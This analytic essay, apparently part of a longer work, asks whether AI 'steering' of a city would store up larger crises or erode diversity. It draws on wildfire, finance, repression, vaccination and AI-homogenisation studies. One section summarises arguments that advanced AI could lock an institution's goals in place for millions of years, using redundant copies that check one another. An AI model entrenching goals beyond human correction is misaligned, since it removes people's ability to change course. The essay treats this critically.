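Suppose fuel on a hillside grows by one unit a year, and a fire burns all of it and does damage equal to the square of the fuel burnt. Yearly fires would each do 1 unit of damage, or 20 units over 20 years. If the fire service prevents every fire for 19 years and fails in the twentieth, that fire burns 20 units of fuel and does 20² = 400 units of damage.

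The result depends on the square. If damage is fuel raised to the power p, and a fire comes every T years, then

average damage per year = Tᵖ/T = Tᵖ⁻¹

With p = 2, longer gaps between fires mean more damage per year. With p = 1, damage is proportional to fuel, so both histories do 20 units of damage. With p below 1, one large fire does less damage than many small ones. If fuel did not accumulate, suppression would only reduce damage, because the one fire that escaped would do 1 unit instead of 20.

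Fuel may also stop accumulating. If dead wood rots as fast as it falls once there are 4 units on the ground, the fire in the twentieth year does 16 units of damage. This is more than any single yearly fire does, but less than 20 of them combined. Preventing small fires can therefore make the worst fire larger while reducing the total harm. A village that could not survive a loss of 10 units at once would still be right to prefer the small fires.

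### What happened when the fires stopped

Trees in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico bear scars from fires that wounded them without killing them, and researchers can use the growth rings to date each scar to the year. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) used scars from 110 sites to identify 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899, usually about three years apart and never more than twelve. These fires cleared dead wood and small trees but left the big trees standing.

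After 1899 there was no significant fire for 78 years. Since 1995, severe fires have destroyed the forest on a quarter of the landscape, and large areas have turned to shrubs and grass. Wion and colleagues simulated similar fires by placing severely burned patches at random on the map. The simulated fires destroyed an average of 38 percent of the sites with fire-scarred trees per 30-year period. Such severe fires cannot have been normal in earlier centuries, because the trees scarred by small fires would not have survived them.

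Firefighting was only one reason for the long gap between fires. Livestock ate the grass that used to carry small fires, and Indigenous people could no longer burn the land as they had. A warmer, drier climate has also made recent fires worse. The record supports the claim that a forest can become more dangerous when its small fires stop, but it isn't enough to separate the effect of firefighting from the effects of these other causes.

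Suppression can also make the typical fire more severe even where no fuel builds up. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated millions of fires to compare different levels of firefighting under identical weather and fuel. Firefighters can easily put out mild fires but do almost nothing about the most intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly severe. Maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, and raised average severity as much as 102 years of climate change would. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the area burnt, compared with 4 percent without suppression.

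These figures are not evidence that suppression causes more damage overall. Suppose 95 of 100 fires are mild and 5 are severe, and firefighters put out 90 of the mild ones. Severe fires rise from 5 percent of the total to 50 percent, but there are still five of them. In the simulation, suppression also reduced the total area burnt. As the climate dried, that area grew faster under suppression, doubling every 14 years with maximum suppression and every 39 years with none, but it started from a lower level. People used to few fires would find such rapid change hard to cope with. The model also leaves out the extra fuel that past suppression would have left behind, so it may understate the full effect.

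Other evidence is more favourable to fire suppression. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a 2013 simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, strong active suppression cut the area burnt by up to about 89 percent, and climate change made little difference to that percentage. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, a 2025 review, describes the long-term effects of suppression as still undetermined because few researchers have monitored them.

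Fuel also matters much less in some places than in others. On the southern California coast, extreme winds drove the Woolsey Fire of 2018 across land that had nearly all burned before, much of it two or three times. Further north, the Hanly Fire of 1964 and the Tubbs Fire of 2017 crossed much the same ground in similar winds. The Hanly Fire destroyed about 100 buildings and killed nobody, while the Tubbs Fire destroyed more than 5,500 and killed 22 people. Between the two fires, the nearby city of Santa Rosa grew from about 30,000 people to 170,000, and the build-up there was mainly of houses rather than fuel.

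### Calm markets and borrowed money

In finance, the debt that builds up during calm periods makes a later crisis worse. The American economist Hyman Minsky argued in the 1970s that a long calm leads people to take more risk, which eventually ends the calm.

Suppose a bank's worst recent annual loss was 10 percent of its investments, so it funds every 100 euros of investments with 12 euros of its own money and 88 borrowed. After a long calm, its worst recent annual loss is 4 percent, and it uses only 5 euros of its own money and borrows 95. A 7 percent loss that the bank would have survived before now makes it bankrupt.

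In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014), Brunnermeier and Sannikov derive a similar result without assuming that anyone forgets past crises. Investors in their model absorb ordinary losses by paying themselves less. After a large enough loss they have to sell assets, which lowers prices and causes more losses for everyone who holds the same assets. If outside shocks become smaller, investors borrow more, and the swings during a crisis can become more extreme, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the "volatility paradox". Better ways for investors to insure one another can also make the system less stable, because investors again borrow more.

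The years before 2008 seem to fit the idea that preventing small disturbances causes larger ones. In a 2004 speech on what economists called the Great Moderation, Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, noted that the variability of American growth had halved since the mid-1980s. He gave better monetary policy much of the credit. Four years later the United States was in its worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

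*Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) examines 60 countries, with some records going back to 1800. Banking crises were more likely when the swings in a country's stock market had been smaller than their long-run trend, and the effect was strongest if the calm had lasted five years. The size of the swings did not by itself predict crises. Their fuller paper, *Learning from History*, reports that lending and debt built up excessively during these calm periods, which is consistent with Minsky's argument.

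On a standard test of warning signals, low volatility scored about 76 percent. This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pre-crisis period as more dangerous than a randomly chosen ordinary one; guessing would score 50 percent. The result is good evidence that calm often comes before a crisis, but weaker evidence that regulators cause crises by creating calm. Markets can be calm for many other reasons, and optimism may produce both the calm and the lending that precedes a crisis.

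Brunnermeier and Sannikov still recommend that regulators intervene, by making banks keep more of their profits in good times and relaxing the rules in bad times. This is also negative feedback, but it acts on banks' financial cushions instead of trying to smooth prices.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in "Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises" (2025) that AI could make markets calmer on most days but crises more severe. When a shock is small, a bank's AI may calculate that it is best to hold or buy, which steadies the market. When the shock is large, it may predict that other banks will sell and try to sell first. A run that once took days could then take minutes. The argument is theoretical, and the outcome would depend on the goals banks gave their systems.

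A long calm also leaves a steering system with few crises to learn from. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, argued that learning from past data is usually a bad way to predict fundamental shifts in society, and that a model of the mechanism with a little of the right data often does better. AI can help build such models too, so the objection is to learning from past data, not to AI in general. For a bank, this is a reason to track debt as well as prices.

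### Does repression store up revolt?

In politics, preventing small disturbances might let anger build up, and anger is much harder to measure than debt. The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed the research in 2007 and found that governments almost always respond to challenges with repression. Its effect on later protest was far less clear. Some studies found that repression increased protest, others that it reduced protest, and others that it had no effect.

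Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya is one of the clearest in which repression worked. Lyall reported that after Russian artillery shelled villages more or less at random, insurgent attacks from those villages fell by about 24 percent compared with similar villages that were not shelled. But he measured the effect over months, which is too short a time to show whether the shelling led to worse violence later.

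In a 2019 study spanning eight decades, Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov compared Ukrainian communities that had suffered more or less severely in Stalin's famine of the early 1930s. The communities that had suffered most behaved more loyally as long as Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, but showed more opposition when the threat receded. Their resentment outlasted the force that had suppressed it. However, a famine that killed millions of people is hardly a case of preventing a small disturbance, and milder steering might leave no such resentment.

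Closing peaceful outlets also seems dangerous. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found in 2010 that ethnic groups with no share in government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. Groups that were better able to organise also rebelled more.

The importance of organisation may explain why the studies of repression disagree. Repression can make people angrier while destroying the groups through which they would act. If anger doubles but the ability to organise falls by three-quarters, there may be less revolt for years, until a lost war or a split among the rulers lets people organise again. The Chinese protest data are not enough to settle this because they do not distinguish contentment from fear. Unlike dead wood, anger can also fade, or people can get what they were asking for.

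### Prevention that removes the fuel

Vaccination prevents an enormous number of small disturbances, usually without making larger ones more likely. A child vaccinated against measles is normally immune, whereas one who has avoided it by luck can still catch it later and contribute to a larger outbreak.

An incomplete programme can fail in the way critics of control describe. Rubella is usually mild in children, but it can severely damage an unborn baby if a pregnant woman catches it. Greece began vaccinating one-year-olds in about 1975 but reached fewer than half of them throughout the 1980s. This made rubella less common, so more girls grew up having had neither the disease nor the vaccine. In 1993 an epidemic spread among young adults, and doctors confirmed that the infection had harmed 25 babies before birth. The remedy was to vaccinate more people rather than allow frequent small outbreaks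 again.

The effect of deposit insurance is less clear. It guarantees people's savings if their bank fails, so they have no reason to join a panic. More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before federal insurance began in 1934, and nine failed that year. Insurance was only part of the reason, since many of the weakest banks had already closed. Insured depositors also have less reason to care what their bank does with their money, so risk can build up. In a 2002 study of 61 countries, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, particularly where institutions were weak. Good supervision can limit this effect by stopping banks from taking on too much risk.

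### Testing for a build-up

Preventing small disturbances is likely to increase total harm if their cause keeps growing while the regulator prevents them, nothing else removes that cause, damage rises faster than the cause does, and the regulator eventually fails. The build-up does no damage if the regulator never fails, but nobody can guarantee that a fire service or a police force never will.

The invented city could apply this test to each of its policies. A payment of 250 euros toward the minimum income keeps a household from falling behind on its rent, so it reduces the debt that might have led to an eviction. Automatic stabilisers broadly work the same way. If the city instead moves posts about damp flats down the news feed, the damp keeps spreading. A hiring subsidy may help sound firms survive a bad year, but after ten years it may also be supporting hundreds of firms that would all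 close at once if the city ran out of money.

To tell the difference, the city has to measure the conditions that could cause a larger disturbance as well as the small disturbances themselves. For rents, this means tracking arrears and unrepaired flats alongside protests. If arrears double while protests stay rare, the lack of protest is a reason to worry. Holling and Meffe's warning about agencies that stop monitoring applies here, because a city is most likely to cut these measurements when everything seems to be going well.

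Where nobody can measure the build-up, as with anger, letting some small disturbances happen may be safer. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. Kreider and colleagues simulated one way to do this, in which firefighters let mild fires spread and fought the intense ones harder. Compared with no firefighting, this reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 15 to 17 percent. A steering system that acts only when conditions leave a wide band would work similarly. It would still need to act early and strongly against the few disturbances that could do lasting damage.

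Letting small disturbances happen also causes harm. More mild fires mean more days of smoke. If the city lets weak firms fail one at a time to make a mass closure less likely, some people lose their jobs each year. Those people will want to know how good the evidence is that a mass closure would otherwise have happened.

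## Does steering reduce diversity and make its own targets hard to change?

Critics fear that steering would make people more alike and make its own targets hard to change. The disturbances a steering system would remove include people who live differently from their neighbours or think the council has chosen the wrong target. The two fears are linked because a city usually replaces a target only after somebody has shown, by argument or example, that another would be better.

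### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that fallible people need "different experiments of living" as much as different opinions, provided the experiments don't injure anyone else. Customs record what earlier generations learned, but those generations may have seen too little or drawn the wrong lesson, and even a good custom will not suit everyone. Mill expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice. Nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so a society has to put up with many that fail.

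Suppose four families in the invented city share a large house, and three of the eight parents give up paid work to look after all the children. The steering system counts them as missing from the workforce and offers them heavily subsidised jobs. If they accept, employment rises slightly, and nobody finds out whether shared childcare was a better way to live.

Mill's historical evidence was weaker. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths" and claimed that conformity had kept China stationary for thousands of years. But China changed a great deal in that time, and it had printed books and paper money centuries before Europe did.

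The German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf (1958) observed in *Out of Utopia* that utopias, whether pleasant or horrible, have no serious disagreement and no real change. People are born, trained for a job and eventually replaced, but all this activity keeps the society as it is. He was attacking sociologists such as the American Talcott Parsons, who described real societies in much the same way, as systems in "homoeostasis". Their theory could explain a rebel only as a fault that had somehow got into the system.

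Dahrendorf thought conflict was the main force behind change and a society without visible conflict ought to arouse suspicion. Since nobody knows what an ideal society looks like, people must keep arguing about values and policies. He used "conflict" to cover parliamentary debate and talks between unions and employers as well as strikes and civil wars, and a good argument for debate does not by itself justify war.

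Dahrendorf was proposing a way to study societies, not reporting a test, and he accepted that the equilibrium model suits some problems. A society without conflict can still change, because a new crop or machine can transform it before any conflict arises. Dahrendorf also thought that neither a philosopher-king nor a dictator could abolish conflict for good. If he was right, a steering system could delay change but not end it.

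*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes a similar argument in machine learning terms. People in different positions notice different errors, so a policy that minimises one kind of error for everybody weakens a society's ability to detect the others. For example, a policy that maximises national income may destroy a traditional livelihood, and national income does not measure what that livelihood meant to people. This argument is also theoretical, though the example is familiar.

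### Helbing's diversity collapse

In his 2015 paper, Helbing described how steering might destroy variety. A government asks a very powerful AI for the best solution to a problem, then imposes it through punishment or manipulation. Minorities come under pressure because they seem to add "unnecessary complexity". People begin to behave alike, and the resulting "diversity collapse" leaves society much less able to innovate and withstand shocks. Helbing pointed out that new ideas always start with a minority, and often with a mistake. European porcelain, for instance, came out of attempts to make gold.

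The best evidence for part of this argument concerns group judgement. If 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1. If a shared influence gives their errors a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average rises to about 5, which is about the same as for four independent people.

Helbing and three colleagues, led by Jan Lorenz, tested this on 144 students in Zurich in a 2011 study. When the students could see one another's answers to factual questions, they grew more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. But Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that influence could improve a group's estimate when nobody in the network was especially central, and that it did harm when one person had much more influence than the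 rest. An AI that advises everybody in a city would have a similarly central position.

Helbing also compares society to an ecosystem, which may collapse if it loses too many species. Ecologists have good experimental evidence for a milder claim. In a long-running grassland experiment in Minnesota, David Tilman and colleagues found that plots with more plant species had steadier total growth from year to year, even though the individual species varied more. Different species do well in different years, so their ups and downs partly cancel.

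A city with 20 industries could benefit in the same way, since one bad year would be unlikely to ruin them all. This doesn't show that religious or political variety protects a society, because people with different beliefs can co-operate or go to war, and grasses can't. Helbing also claims that a collapse in diversity often ends in war, but he bases this mainly on the analogy and on general remarks about totalitarian regimes. He notes that fundamental innovation happens mostly in free, democratic countries, but those countries are also richer, which may explain the difference.

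He has continued to warn about societies run on cybernetic principles. In a 2025 review, *Emerging Cybernetic Societies in the Age of Nano-, Neuro- and Quantum Technologies*, he discusses devices inside the body and nanotechnology that might eventually let people act on the world by thought alone. He sees enormous opportunities in them and a high risk of accidents and misuse. A steering system that could use such devices might put pressure on dissenters before they spoke, but nobody has built anything close to that.

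### When people and an AI learn from each other

A society could also lose variety without anybody trying to steer it. Suppose a resident guesses that rents will rise by 6 percent and mentions this to a chatbot. The chatbot's developer trains its next model on such conversations, and the new model gives her 6 percent as the likely increase. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the figure came from her own guess.

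Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. A group of people try to estimate an unknown number, and each keeps taking new measurements that contain random errors. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back to everyone. It multiplies the certainty of each person's belief by a weight λ₁, and each person multiplies the certainty of the AI's belief by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's certainty at face value. With n people, the group is sure to miss the truth if

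n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and sure to reach it eventually otherwise.

This happens because each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies certainty by this product. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so recycled certainty soon fades. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and recycled certainty grows about 45-fold in 20 round trips, though it contains no new information. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the recycled certainty outweighs them and the accidental errors of the first few rounds become permanent.

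The result is less alarming than the low weight of 0.11 suggests. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so large groups don't automatically cross the threshold. They also argue that giving each user a personal AI would merely create many small echo chambers. By their formula, though, an echo chamber with one person and one AI locks in only if the product of the two weights exceeds 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's belief more weight than its own. The model also omits fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, such as rent figures it looks up.

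The researchers next replaced the numbers with opinions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with views on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an expert that summarised everyone's views and gave them the summary. After 200 rounds, the simulated people had nearly identical opinions. On each of the four topics, they ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were the extreme positions. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and copies of one model probably agree more readily than strangers do.

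Their test on real users is more valuable. It used about 838,000 conversations (before filtering) held over a year between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers extracted the ideas in people's messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three replacements they could examine.

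Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, messages about values became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for other influences, variety fell after replacements on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They call the evidence early and are not certain why variety fell. People may, for example, have used each new model for different tasks because it was good at different things. The study is a reason to look for the loop in larger and newer data, which AI companies have but outside researchers mostly lack.

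### Do people who use AI produce the same ideas?

Experiments give clearer evidence that AI can make people's work more alike. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas higher on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported a stronger effect in 2025, when they reanalysed a set of brainstorming experiments. In one task, people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. Only 6 percent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent from people working without it. Nine of the ChatGPT users, who had no contact with one another, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

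AI can also pull people toward a particular culture. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 Indians and Americans write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI that suggested how to continue each sentence. They report that the suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward American styles and removed some of its cultural detail.

Using several companies' models might not help much. A team led by Liwei Jiang asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The team reported in 2025 that nearly all of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

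But some studies have found the opposite. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues ran an experiment in which more than 800 people from over 40 countries saw example ideas before contributing their own. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. After AI programs began to beat the best humans, the players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before.

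The results probably differ because people used the AI differently. Someone who asks a chatbot for a toy idea and accepts the answer will get much the same idea as everyone else, whereas a Go player who loses to a strange move has a reason to question what teachers have always taught. The models in these studies are also old by late 2026 standards, and people can tell a newer one to avoid the obvious answer, though most people won't.

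None of these experiments involved a steering system, which would use incentives as well as suggestions. Still, they suggest that such a system might increase variety in a city if it showed residents many workable ways to live, but would probably reduce it if it recommended the same best choice to everybody.

### Storing a goal for a million years

A society that had lost much of its variety could still change course if its institutions drifted from their original goals. Human institutions tend to drift because founders die and their successors read the founding documents differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could end this drift, making it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

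Their argument begins with the fact that computers can copy information exactly and repair it. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its goals in different places, and each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. The goals are lost only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year, which has about a one in 80 million chance of happening.

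The meaning of a text can change even when its wording is preserved. Judges, for example, are still interpreting eighteenth-century phrases about cruel punishment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose preserving an interpreter too. An institution can store an AI that understands what the founders wanted and start a fresh copy, unchanged since it was stored, whenever a new case arises. Other copies could run the institution and check one another for disloyalty.

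This argument is about what is possible, and it depends on three conditions. The AI must pursue the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The copies must fail independently, because a flaw they all share, or a person with access to all nine, would defeat the repair scheme. The institution must be powerful enough that no rival can overthrow it. The argument therefore applies much more to the permanent world government that Bryan Caplan feared than to a city, where a council can lose an election even if it has a perfect record of its 95 percent target.

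The argument does rule out the common, comforting belief that every regime eventually decays. Drift has ended bad institutions as well as good ones. By giving its rules an expiry date, a city would deliberately restore some of the forgetting that better computers remove.

### The rising cost of staying out

A target can also become hard to change because everyone has adapted to it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term "gravitational pull" for the way each person who joins a scoring system makes it harder for the rest to stay out. They compare people who want to stay out to a business today that would prefer not to be on the internet.

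Suppose the invented city offers tenants a reliability score, and every tenant would pay 30 euros a month to avoid being scored. Landlords become suspicious of people without a score and charge them an extra euro a month for each percent of tenants who have one. While fewer than 30 percent have joined, tenants are better off staying out. Above 30 percent, they are better off joining, so more people join and the extra charge rises until everyone has a score. A tenant who left would then pay an extra 100 euros a month. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because no tenant can do better by changing only their own choice. Yet all of them would be 30 euros a month better off if nobody had a score.

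A high membership rate is therefore poor evidence that people like a system. The operator also gains a lot of power because it could expel people, which Cristianini and Scantamburlo compare to excommunication. They say people might start to judge themselves and their friends by the score. Voters who grew up doing so might see little reason to change it.

They describe a further danger in rewards that depend on what other people do. Suppose a system rewards residents for being close to the city's average on some habit, such as how much they spend, and everyone moves halfway to the average each year. The average stays the same, but after four years people are only a sixteenth as far from it as they were. A chart of the average would not show that nearly all the variety had disappeared.

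A system's success can also make its target harder to change. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) uses a thought experiment about AI that optimises taxes to show that some harms come from a system working as intended. The optimisation leaves out political values that conflict with its objective, and replaces people's sense of what they owe one another with a calculation. Making the system more accurate or transparent would not prevent these harms. A resident who thinks fairness requires the rich to pay more, even if that lowers the total, is asking for a different objective, and the better the current figures look, the harder it is to get that request heard.

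All of this rests on theory and small examples, and large systems do sometimes lose their users. Many people have left social networks that once seemed unavoidable, usually because a rival offered something better, but a government's steering system would have no rival inside the city.

### Conformity without computers

Defenders of steering can reply that societies enforced conformity long before AI. Mill complained in 1859 that the English read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes and fears. He blamed schools, newspapers, trade and better transport, and above all the power of public opinion. He also noticed that conformity allows constant change, as long as everyone changes together, as with fashions in clothes.

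States have gone much further in reducing diversity. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire reported to France's revolutionary government that at least six million of the country's people could not speak French, and he recommended wiping out the regional languages. Schools later punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan, and by the late twentieth century few children were learning either at home. Teachers and a widely shared belief that a nation should have one language were enough to bring this about without a steering system.

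So a steered city should be compared with a real one, with its existing pressures, and a limited system might do better. Few people can risk an unusual life if a failed experiment would leave them hungry. In 2002 France let unemployed people who started a business keep their right to benefits if it failed. Johan Hombert and colleagues found that many more people then started firms, and that the new firms were no worse than earlier ones. This is good evidence that a guaranteed minimum can encourage experiments, at least in business. By the same reasoning, the city's 900-euro minimum might allow four families to try sharing a house.

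AI could also help minorities take part in politics. Pournaras and colleagues describe research on using it to turn people's everyday experience into arguments that are taken seriously in public debate, where those who know the right vocabulary have an advantage. But the experiment with Indian writers suggests that the AI might make everyone's experience sound the same.

This history doesn't refute the objection that AI would make conformity harder to escape. Breton speakers could use their language at home, where no teacher heard them, and a system that listened everywhere would leave fewer private places. But the history shows that a society without steering is not necessarily diverse or tolerant.

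### Would a diversity target help?

To guard against uniformity, the designers could tell the system to keep the city diverse, but they would first need a way to measure diversity. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), a study of groups of language models, argues that a good measure should reflect both how many kinds of behaviour there are and how much they differ. It adapts an earlier formula devised for robot swarms. It also warns that diversity is not always desirable, because a uniform team may do better at some tasks.

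A simpler measure is the chance that two residents picked at random live in different ways. If four ways of life each have a quarter of the population, this chance is 75 percent. If a fifth way of life then attracts 4 percent of residents, drawn equally from the others, the chance rises to 76.8 percent. A regulator with a set-point of 75 percent would treat this increase as an error to correct. A minimum of 75 percent would avoid this, but it would protect only the differences that somebody had thought to count.

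Singapore has run a policy of this kind since 1989, without AI. Most of its people live in public housing, and the government limits the share of each official ethnic group in every block and neighbourhood. This has prevented the segregation seen in many other cities. But it also makes the official categories matter more, and it can cost minorities money. If a block has reached its limit for Chinese residents, an Indian owner there cannot sell to a Chinese buyer, and may have to accept a lower price because fewer buyers remain.

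Diversity of opinion is an even worse target. Suppose half the city's voters think that landlords should have to repair damp flats, so the chance that two random voters disagree is 50 percent. Then a doctor shows that the damp is making children ill, and support for repairs rises to 90 percent. The chance of disagreement falls to 18 percent. A system that had to keep it at or above 40 percent would have to promote the landlords' side in the news feed until enough people changed their minds back. Mill wanted different opinions to compete so that people could discover which were right, but this system would prevent them from broadly agreeing on the answer.

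A diversity target therefore answers only part of the objection. It might prevent people from becoming alike in the ways it measures, but it could itself become as hard to change as any other target.

It would probably be better to protect the conditions that allow people to differ, without steering how much they differ. The city could guarantee the right to publish and organise, prevent any one company's AI from advising most residents, and let schools teach in more than one language. It could also exempt a few districts from everything in the steering system except the minimum income, and let them make their own arrangements. People elsewhere could then see what life was like without the system. The council would have to keep those districts exempt even if their employment fell below 95 percent.
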